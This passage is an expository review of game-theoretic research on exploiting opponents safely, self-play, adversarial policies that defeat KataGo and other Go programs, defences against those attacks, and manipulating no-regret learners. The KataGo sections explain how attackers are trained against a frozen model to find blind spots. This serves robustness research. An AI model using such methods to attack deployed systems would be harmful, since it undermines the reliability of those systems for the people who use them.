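3. **Model.** It assumes that the opponent deviates from equilibrium only as much as the evidence has confirmed.
4. **Respond.** It computes a restricted response to this model at one of several values of $p$.
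5. **Certify.** It calculates exactly how much the worst possible opponent could win against this response. If the result is over budget, it rejects the response and tries a lower $p$. Otherwise it plays the response without further changes.

A wrong model can make the program choose an unprofitable strategy, but it can't raise expected losses above the budget, apart from a small numerical error. The last step doesn't use the model and requires only that the program knows the rules and can search the whole game.

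Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents. Twelve played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two serious blunders, and the other twelve deviated from it slightly in many places. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the table shows average gains over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match.

| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents it profited from | Highest exploitability |
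|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands, equilibrium play otherwise | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Certified response | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The simple mixture gained slightly more than the certified response but was almost 14 times as exploitable, because a best response to a nearly perfect opponent is often an extreme strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even a small preference for rock makes constant paper the best response. Using such a strategy half the time carries half its risk.

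The restricted response with a fixed $p$ of 0.5 did almost as well as the certified response and stayed within the budget. Most of the improvement over the mixture therefore came from the restricted response, an idea from 2007. The main benefit of certification is that the designer doesn't have to guess a safe value of $p$. In a smaller test with six opponents, a fixed $p$ of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

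Li and Huang also tested the guarantee against opponents that adapted. One computed a new best response whenever the program changed its strategy. Its largest expected gain in any hand was 0.063 chips, exactly what the program had calculated for that strategy. Without a budget, the same program lost 1.79 chips a hand on average. Another opponent pretended to have a weakness and switched to a best response once the program tried to exploit it. The certified program lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 without a budget.

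These losses are much smaller than the budget allows. A program that used its full budget against a perfect counter-strategy could lose 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would allow no loss on average. The two approaches seem compatible, since a program could use its accumulated credit as the budget.

The guarantee limits losses but does not ensure a profit. The certified program captured only 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge would have gained, and it failed to profit from 11 of the 24 opponents. Most of these deviated only slightly, which takes a lot of data to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that the program needs about 1,000 observations to detect that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but an 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 for each group of situations. With a different statistical test, the program started exploiting one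 of the 12 subtle opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000.

Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they occur in rare positions. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents each made blunders worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a best response, but only when facing a bet in a type of position that seldom arose. The program gained nothing from any of them in 800 hands. Mistakes are also harder to detect in poker because players usually see each other's cards only if nobody folds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of this hidden behaviour a player can observe without giving up its guaranteed minimum payoff.

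### Games too large to solve

Li and Huang's program took about three milliseconds to calculate a strategy's exploitability in Leduc and nearly seven seconds to compute the restricted response. Full-size poker is far too large for either calculation. Programs for such games usually look only a few moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions they reach, and repeat the calculation as the hand continues.

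Milec and colleagues combined this limited search with restricted Nash responses. The main difficulty is tracking exploitability when the program recalculates its strategy mid-hand. Standard techniques ensure that exploitability doesn't increase, but restricted responses allow some increase by design, so the program has to measure it. In a small example where the worst-case loss is 3, one standard technique estimates 3.5 and another estimates 2. The program plays too cautiously if the estimate is too high, and is more exploitable than intended if it is too low.

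Milec and colleagues solve this by keeping the earlier parts of the hand in the calculation. The amount of computation grows with the square of the game's length, which is manageable for poker but not for a long game such as Stratego. Their bound on exploitability adds terms for errors in the estimated values to the bound for restricted Nash responses. In Leduc with $p = 0.5$, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. But against opponents close to equilibrium, errors in the estimated values sometimes made exploitability larger than the gain.

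They also tested full-size no-limit poker against SlumBot, a publicly available program. An unhedged best response, computed from SlumBot's actual strategy, won 1.774 big blinds per hand. The result shows that limited search can find large weaknesses in a known opponent, but not how well hedging works in a game of that size.

Limited search can also miss mistakes that the opponent will make later. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* gives an example from Battleships, with a two-by-two board and a single one-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so a player who hides their ship there always wins. A program that searches one or two moves ahead and assumes perfect play after that finds no advantage in choosing this square.

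The paper's solution is to calculate the value of later positions from the opponent model and a small set of possible continuations. This method found the right square, and also worked on a five-by-five board with more than 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of play. In Leduc, it won 4.2 chips a hand from one very weak opponent, compared with 1 for the earlier method. But a small set of continuations is also a misspecified model of what a free opponent might do, and with only two to choose from, the method couldn't find an unexploitable strategy in Leduc even at the most cautious setting.

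*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a different definition of safety, called *adaptation safety*, which requires only that adapting to an opponent doesn't make a strategy more exploitable than it was at the start. This goal is more realistic when nobody knows the exact equilibrium, but the program keeps any weaknesses it started with.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a program may move from its starting strategy over a whole session. Each change uses up part of a budget, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new strategy and the original. The program estimates the risk of each change and whether saving the budget for later would be better. It also returns to its original strategy if the opponent's recent actions differ too much from earlier ones.

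In a test where the best opportunities came late, this program took 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future. In Leduc, compared with its starting strategy, it gained 0.072 on average against weak opponents and lost 0.013 against the worst opponent in the test.

Limiting divergence doesn't limit losses, however. Multiplying all the stakes in a game by 100 multiplies the possible loss by 100 but leaves the divergence unchanged. Hu and colleagues estimate risk separately, using calibration opponents, and select versions of the program by testing them in complete practice sessions. Unlike Li and Huang, they don't calculate each strategy's loss to the worst possible opponent before playing it, so a new opponent that differs from all those they used could cause larger losses than the tests suggest.

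### Hedging when interests are not opposed

All these methods prepare for an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible. This makes sense in a zero-sum game, where the opponent gains whatever the player loses, but it can be far too cautious in other games. In the pricing example, where a seller sells $10 - 2p_1 + p_2$ units, the worst a rival could do is give its product away. A seller who prepares only for this would charge 2.50. But a rival maximising its own profit would respond by charging about 3.13, and the seller would earn 20.3, less than the 22.2 it earns at the Nash price.

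Damer and Gini propose a method for such games, the *restricted Stackelberg response with safety*. The player specifies how confident it is in its prediction of the opponent's behaviour and how much risk it will accept. If the prediction is wrong, the method mainly assumes the opponent will respond in its own interest, but it also protects against the worst case. In the pricing example, a seller who expects its rival to respond in its own interest would charge 3.57 and earn 22.3. The seller earns slightly more than at the Nash price, but buyers also pay more, because the method protects only the player who uses it.

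## Self-play and the opponents it leaves out

All the hedging methods start from an explicit model, so the player can decide how far to trust it. In self-play, the program's training partners take the model's place. The program learns to do well against them, but the training doesn't ensure that it will do well against other opponents.

Designers who trust such a program anyway are usually thinking of the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. That guarantee requires training to have reached an equilibrium or come close. Nobody expects an exact equilibrium in a large game, so someone must also measure how exploitable the program still is. The game used in training must be the one the program will play, and it must have two players with opposed interests. Any of these conditions can fail even when the others hold.

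### Whether training reached an equilibrium

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always playing rock and repeatedly learns a best response to its latest version. It learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never settles. Each version beats the one before, so a designer who compared only successive versions would think the program was steadily improving.

Training against a mixture of past versions prevents this. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method of this kind, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). A *policy* here is a complete strategy, usually in the form of a neural network. The method builds up a population of policies for each player:

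1. Start with one policy per player, which acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the choice of a policy from the population as a small game, and compute a *meta-strategy* for it, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy by trial and error against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
5. Add the new policy to the population and go back to step 2.

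Several older methods differ only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the cycle above, and putting equal weight on all past policies gives fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the small game gives *double oracle*.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose double oracle starts with constant rock instead of random play. The best response is paper, so the population becomes rock and paper. In the game with only those two policies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose paper. The best response to that is scissors, which joins the population. With all three policies, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, no response earns more than zero, and the process can stop.

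A designer who stopped one step earlier would be left with a strategy of always playing paper, which is an exact equilibrium of the small game but has an exploitability of 1 in the real one. Double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of a two-player game only if it finds exact best responses and continues until no best response gains anything. In a large game, step 4 finds only approximate responses, so an improvement may still exist when a round of training fails to find one.

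Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a new policy trained to respond only to equilibrium policies learns nothing about positions those policies never reach. They therefore give every policy in the population at least a small probability.

They designed a test to measure how far agents overfit to their training partners. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random numbers at the start, and then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average reward of pairs that did not, the proportional loss is

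$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

They call the effect *joint-policy correlation*. The next table compares agents that learned independently, each treating the other as part of its surroundings, with agents from a faster version of PSRO. The figures are the two agents' combined rewards. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. In the gathering game, agents collect apples. In the pathfinding game, both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

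| Game | Independent, same run | Independent, different runs | Loss | Population, same run | Population, different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | none |

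On the largest laser-tag map, independent learners lost almost three quarters of their reward when they met an agent from another run of the same program. Population training nearly tripled the reward with unfamiliar partners and slightly reduced it with familiar ones. But in the gathering and pathfinding games there was hardly any overfitting, and the population-trained agents did about 6% and 14% worse even with unfamiliar partners.

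Laser tag isn't zero-sum, because an agent loses no points when the other hits it. The test therefore shows only that success with training partners is a poor predictor of success with others, not that independent learners failed to find an equilibrium. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models. Attackers trained against a fixed defender worked mainly against that defender.

### The attacks on KataGo

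Go seemed much safer because it is a two-player zero-sum game, and idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium in such games. Some researchers had also argued that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors matter less among skilled players of real games, where a player who beats the champion would normally beat everyone the champion beats.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger.

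The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker had to make legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It was therefore best-responding to an unusually good model of its opponent, although that model usually left out KataGo's search.

Their first attacker exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

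They repeated the training against this repaired version and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new attacker induces KataGo to build a large group that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often discovers the danger only one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* had the following success against KataGo without the added rule:

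| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Amateurs can beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

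Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. People adapted better than the attacker did. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer assistance. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

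KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

This weakness hardly matters against opponents who resemble the ones in training, and professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years without finding it. Suppose a losing mistake arises in one self-play game in 10,000. Correcting it would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. But an attacker who can bring about the position in every game will almost certainly win. KataGo's false estimates resemble the untested beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium, because two copies of KataGo rarely create the positions that would expose them.

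### Defences and where they stand in 2026

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate soon fell close to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

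In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In *iterated adversarial training*, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against the latest KataGo and training KataGo to beat that attacker. They also built a Go program around a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's *convolutional* network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which might explain why it misjudged large loops.

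The next table shows how new attackers did against each defence. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, supplies the 27% figure.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
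| Nine rounds of training | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version needs 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. The transformer program needs 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans.

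Each defence worked against the attacks the program had trained on. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers, but it still lost to cyclic attacks that differed in the size of the loop or the shape of the stones inside it. Human players hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the variants in the same way. The "gift" attack, a new kind of attack, induces KataGo to give away two stones. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevents KataGo from capturing a stone in return.

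The defences made attacking harder. The separately trained attacker in the table stopped improving at a 4% win rate against a defender with 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the original KataGo at that setting. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to beat them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers can find attacks with less computing power.

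They suspect that self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, since the transformer program had it too and playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But the weakness doesn't require self-play. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a later paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, compared two networks that had learned from a million human games. The original cyclic attack succeeded 70% of the time against a convolutional network and 24% of the time against one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Large loops are rare in human games as well as in self-play, so a lack of examples could explain the weakness in both cases. The lower success rate is weak evidence of safety, because Ju and colleagues measured it on 24 existing games instead of training a new attacker.

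KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a mixed account of the defences in a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, which appeared by the end of March 2026. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but Wu considers the underlying problem "still unsolved". A loop can interact with neighbouring groups in so many ways that some combination will always be missing from the training data. Wu adds that people often grasp the idea from a few examples, while the network needs to see very many variations. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has also released networks based on transformers. These play better, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer program is a reason not to assume that they resist cyclic attacks.

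### What a trained attacker can measure

The attacks show that results against ordinary opponents don't measure exploitability. In a small game, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly by working backwards from the end of the game and finding the opponent's best action at every information set. The certified responses in Leduc get their limits this way. Wang and colleagues note that exact calculation is feasible in some games, such as poker, for which they cite a 2011 method, but not in Go, which has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions.

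In a larger game, researchers train an attacker and see how much it wins. If $\tilde y$ is the attacker's strategy, then

$$e(x) \ge v - u(x,\tilde y),$$

because the worst opponent for $x$ must do at least as well as $\tilde y$. A trained attacker therefore gives only a lower bound.

The bound can be very informative when the attack succeeds. Suppose a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours so that the game's value is zero. If an attacker wins a share $w$ of its games, its opponent's exploitability is at least $2w-1$. The 97.3% win rate against KataGo gives a bound of 0.946, close to the maximum of 1.

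A failed attack shows much less about a defender than a successful one does. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, three of the intermediate defenders seemed fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer than the earlier ones, beat all three. Their own attackers had done poorly because they got stuck during training, not because these defenders were safer than the others.

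The ninth attacker's 42% win rate against the final defender proves that the defender makes terrible mistakes, since a player with such a crude strategy should almost never beat a superhuman program. Even this win rate doesn't strictly prove any exploitability, because the formula gives −0.16. But a strong player who used the same trick only when it was likely to work might do considerably better.

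The same difficulty arises with Solly, which Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Reasoning*) trained by self-play to play the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player has a hidden hand of digits. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit occurs across all hands, such as "four 2s", and each bid must be higher than the last. If all the other players challenge a bid and the bidder stands by it, the players count the digits. The bidder receives 1 from each opponent if the bid was correct and otherwise pays 1 to each.

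In a two-player version with three digits per hand, Solly won 48 of 100 hands against elite human players, who had played for high stakes on Wall Street. Its average result was −0.04 a hand, with a standard error of 0.10, so the loss could reflect a small weakness or just bad luck. A trained attacker gave clearer evidence of a weakness, winning an average of 0.12 a hand against Solly over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.03.

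In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained attackers against a series of Solly's earlier versions. The attackers' average winnings fell from about 1 a round against a version with very little training to about 0.25 against the later ones (the most a player could win by bidding was 2). Making the attacker's network four times as large didn't help, which suggests that network size wasn't the obstacle. But a larger network trained the same way can still miss the same weaknesses, so Dewey and colleagues treat 0.25 as a lower bound on what an attacker could win.

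Trained attackers remain the main option in games too complex for exact calculation. Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses them to test agents for two-player video games. Searching directly for situations in which an agent plays badly takes less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does this with a method called MADRID, which needs no trained attacker. But this kind of search, like a trained attacker, can miss failures.

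Winnings against a fixed set of opponents can be a misleading measure of how exploitable a program is. Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO in Leduc poker, a game small enough for them to calculate exactly how far each result was from equilibrium. PSRO won more against the fixed opponents than a method based on fictitious play, but the other method eventually reached a lower exploitability. They suggest that PSRO had learned to recognise and exploit weak opponents, and ended up somewhat further from equilibrium as a result.

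### When the trained game is a simplified one

An exact calculation covers only the game the computer solved. Designers often simplify a large game before training by leaving out some actions or treating similar situations as identical. A strategy that is unexploitable in the simplified game may be very exploitable in the full one.

In the small poker game with a $2 pot, the first player holds a king or a jack and bets $1 or $10, and the second player holds a queen and calls or folds. If a designer leaves out the $10 bet to make the game easier to solve, the second player breaks even on average by calling and loses $1 by folding. The second player's equilibrium strategy is therefore to call every time, and its exploitability in the simplified game is zero.

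In the full game, the program faces $10 bets, which did not occur in its training. If it treats them like the nearest bet from training, it calls them too. An opponent can then bet $10 with every king and $1 with every jack, winning $11 half the time and losing $2 the other half, for an average gain of $4.50 a hand. The second player's correct strategy is to call every $1 bet and fold to three quarters of $10 bets, which limits the average loss to $0.75 a hand. The program's exploitability in the full game is therefore $3.75 a hand, and further training in the simplified game would not reduce it.

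Grouping similar hands has the same effect, because an opponent who tells them apart can exploit a strategy that treats them alike. Johanson and colleagues' limit on how much their restricted responses can be exploited therefore holds only in the simplified game, and an opponent in the full game could exceed it.

Larger-scale tests support this concern. Wang and colleagues mention a 2017 method by Lisý and Bowling that uses search to find a lower bound on exploitability in poker games too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling found that existing no-limit programs based on simplified games approximated an equilibrium poorly.

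A designer can reduce the problem by having the program recalculate during play. In the small poker game, a program could add the $10 bet to its model after seeing it and calculate that it should usually fold. The program needs enough time to recalculate and must detect that the new action matters.

Solly's results also come from reduced games. Dewey and colleagues trained it on hands of three or five digits, while their example of a larger game has hands of eight digits, each from 0 to 9. They describe Solly as elite in "reduced-format" Liar's Poker, and it did not play the larger game in its matches or against the attackers.

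Training in the full game doesn't remove the other problems. The "gift" attack worked against KataGo even though KataGo had trained under the rule against repeated positions and its network's input marked the moves that the rule forbids.

### More than two players

With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium carries no guarantee, yet self-play has produced some very strong multiplayer programs, such as Pluribus. MacQueen and Wright's explanation is that multiplayer poker nearly splits into two-player games. This fits Dewey and colleagues' observation that most players in Texas hold'em fold early, so only two are left in many hands after the first round of betting.

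They chose Liar's Poker because all the players stay involved until the end. Solly's learning algorithm has strong convergence guarantees for two players but none for three. Solly still won 54 of 100 hands against two elite humans at once, earning an average of 0.17 a hand. The standard error was 0.15, so the result is consistent with anything from a small loss to a large profit. If the true average were 0.17, distinguishing it clearly from zero would have taken about 300 hands.

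Such results are evidence that self-play can work without a guarantee. But the opponents each played to win for themselves, and a program that does well against them may still be vulnerable to two opponents who work together.

Testing with a trained attacker can miss this danger. In Ge and colleagues' majority-vote game, a player who disagrees with the other two loses a point. Suppose self-play has produced a program that always picks 0. A single attacker facing two copies of the program earns nothing by picking 0 and loses a point by picking 1, so the test finds no weakness. But if one copy faces two opponents who both pick 1, it loses a point every round.

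Dewey and colleagues' three-player test has the same design, with one attacker against two copies of Solly, so the figure of 0.25 does not limit how much two cooperating opponents could win. A stricter test would train two attackers together and reward them for the program's losses. In the majority-vote game, the attackers would only have to learn to both pick 1.

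## Opponents who steer a learner

The attackers that beat KataGo had trained against a frozen copy of it. When a program keeps learning while it plays, opponents can also influence what it learns.

Suppose a learner playing matching pennies wins 1 point if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. It uses fictitious play, so it shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often, or heads if the counts are equal. An opponent who knows this rule can predict the learner's next choice and show the other side.

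| Round | Opponent's heads and tails so far | Learner shows | Opponent shows | Learner's payoff | Opponent's share of heads after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 0.50 |

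The learner loses every round, yet its estimate converges to one half, which is how often the opponent shows heads. A designer who compared the estimate with the record would find nothing wrong. The model is still misspecified, because it treats the opponent as a coin with a fixed bias. If the learner tossed a coin whenever the counts were equal, it would still lose every even round, so its loss would only halve.

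### What no-regret learning guarantees

Written as a formula, a learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t).$$

Here $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the learner's and the opponent's choices in round $t$. After 1,000 rounds of this match, the learner has lost 1,000 points. It would have broken even by always showing heads, so its regret is 1,000, or 1 per round. Fictitious play is not a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose expected regret per round falls towards zero as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

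*Multiplicative weights* is a common no-regret algorithm. It weights each action by $e^{\eta S}$, where $S is the total the action would have earned so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate its performance against an opponent who alternates as in the table. With $\eta = 0.1$, it breaks even in odd rounds and loses 0.10 in even ones, for an average loss of 0.05 a round instead of 1. A smaller learning rate reduces the loss further.

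In a two-player zero-sum game, a no-regret learner earns at least the value of the game, $v$, on average in the long run, even if it has no correct model of its opponent:

1. Let $\bar y$ be the opponent's overall frequencies. Some single action earns at least $v$ a round against $\bar y$, because no opponent strategy can hold every reply below $v$.
2. The learner's total equals the total of the best single action minus the regret, so it is at least $Tv - R_T$.
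3. Since $R_T/T$ falls towards zero, the learner's average is at least $v$ in the limit.

Short matches are riskier. If the learner uses multiplicative weights with $m$ actions, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Assos and colleagues' results imply that no opponent can win more than

$$\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}$$

above the value over $T$ rounds. A slow learner takes a long time to stop making a mistake, which is the first term. A fast learner reacts so strongly that the opponent can anticipate it, which is the second. With two actions, the best learning rate limits the loss to about 118 points in 10,000 rounds, or 0.012 a round. Over 100 rounds the limit is 0.12 a round.

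### Steering a no-regret learner

In other games, a rival can sometimes gain far more. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most that a leader can earn by publicly committing to a strategy when a follower plays a best response to it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a rival can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner, under mild conditions on the game. The rival plays the leader's strategy until the learner has adapted to it.

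They also give a game where the rival can earn more by changing strategy partway through. The rival chooses the row and the learner chooses the column, and the rival's payoff is listed first. The 0.1 replaces a very small number in the original.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. A rival that commits to Bottom more than half the time makes Middle the learner's best response and loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, the rival earns at most 0 on average, whichever column the learner plays.

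Now suppose the learner always chooses the column with the best total so far, and the rival plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Rival | Learner | Rival's gain | Learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| Next 50 or so | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| Last 450 or so | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

By round 500, Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. When the rival switches, Left soon falls behind Right, but Middle takes the whole second half to make up its deficit. The learner therefore keeps choosing Right, and the rival earns about 0.9 a round.

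The learner finishes with a payoff of about zero. The best single column would have earned about the same, so the learner has almost no regret. But in each of the 450 rounds when it chose Right, it would have earned 1 more by choosing Middle. Ordinary regret does not capture this loss because it compares the learner's payoff only with the payoff from playing one column for the whole match.

Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every *mean-based* learner, one that rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best action's. Multiplicative weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based. As the 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the rival's gain approaches 1 per round. The plan can't beat the Stackelberg value in a zero-sum game or against a no-regret learner with only two actions.

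Finding the rival's best possible plan is harder. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best plan against fictitious play in every game, but the shortfall in the games they use for the proof may be only a single round's payoff. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) extends the result to multiplicative weights, with a shortfall that grows in proportion to the length of the match. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives another hardness proof, based on the problem of finding large sets of unconnected points in a network. These results offer learners little protection because a rival doesn't need the best plan, as in the example, where switching rows once was enough.

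A rival can do worse against several learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the rival earns less than the Stackelberg value.

### Feigned preferences

A learner may also try to discover what its opponent wants. This is common in *security games*, where a defender commits to a schedule of guards and an attacker observes the schedule before choosing a target. If the defender doesn't know the attacker's preferences, it can try different schedules and learn from the attacker's responses. The attacker can then respond as if it had different preferences, a tactic that *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) calls imitative deception.

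Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets. If the attacker attacks an unguarded target, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at target A or 1 at target B. If the target is guarded, both players get 0.

| Attacker's behaviour | Guard at A, guard at B | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
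|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75%, 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Acts as if A were also worth 1 | 50%, 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 |

In both rows the attacker attacks A. An honest attacker likes both targets equally under the 75–25 schedule, and Gan and colleagues assume that an attacker facing a tie picks the target that is better for the defender. The defender can't detect the lie, because the attacker behaves exactly as someone with the false preferences would.

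Gan and colleagues prove that in security games an attacker can always do best by making the defender learn the defender's own *maximin strategy*, the one with the best worst-case payoff. The defender could have calculated that strategy without observing anyone, so deception cancels the benefit of learning, but it can't push the defender below the payoff that the strategy guarantees.

Their analysis leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning. For instance, if the defender tests a 60–40 schedule, an attacker who pretends to value both targets equally must attack B and earn 0.60, although attacking A would earn 1.20. But if the lie succeeds, the attacker gains 0.75 in every later round, which would make up for even 100 such tests within 80 rounds.

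Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the analysis to Stackelberg games in general and show that followers can efficiently calculate the best false preferences. In one version of their example, an honest follower gets 0.01 and the leader gets 0.99. By lying, the follower raises its payoff to 1 and reduces the leader's to 0.

People can also misreport preferences to their own software. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study firms that each tell a no-regret program their production cost and let it choose their output. In a scaled-up version of their example, the price is 60 minus total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If both firms report honestly, each produces 10 units and earns 100. If one firm instead reports a cost of 22.5, its program produces more, the other firm's program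 cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 112.5. The other firm has the same incentive. In the equilibrium of this reporting game, both claim a cost of 24 and each earns only 72, while the price falls from 40 to 36. Buyers gain from the lower price, unlike the buyers who paid more because of the faulty demand models.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

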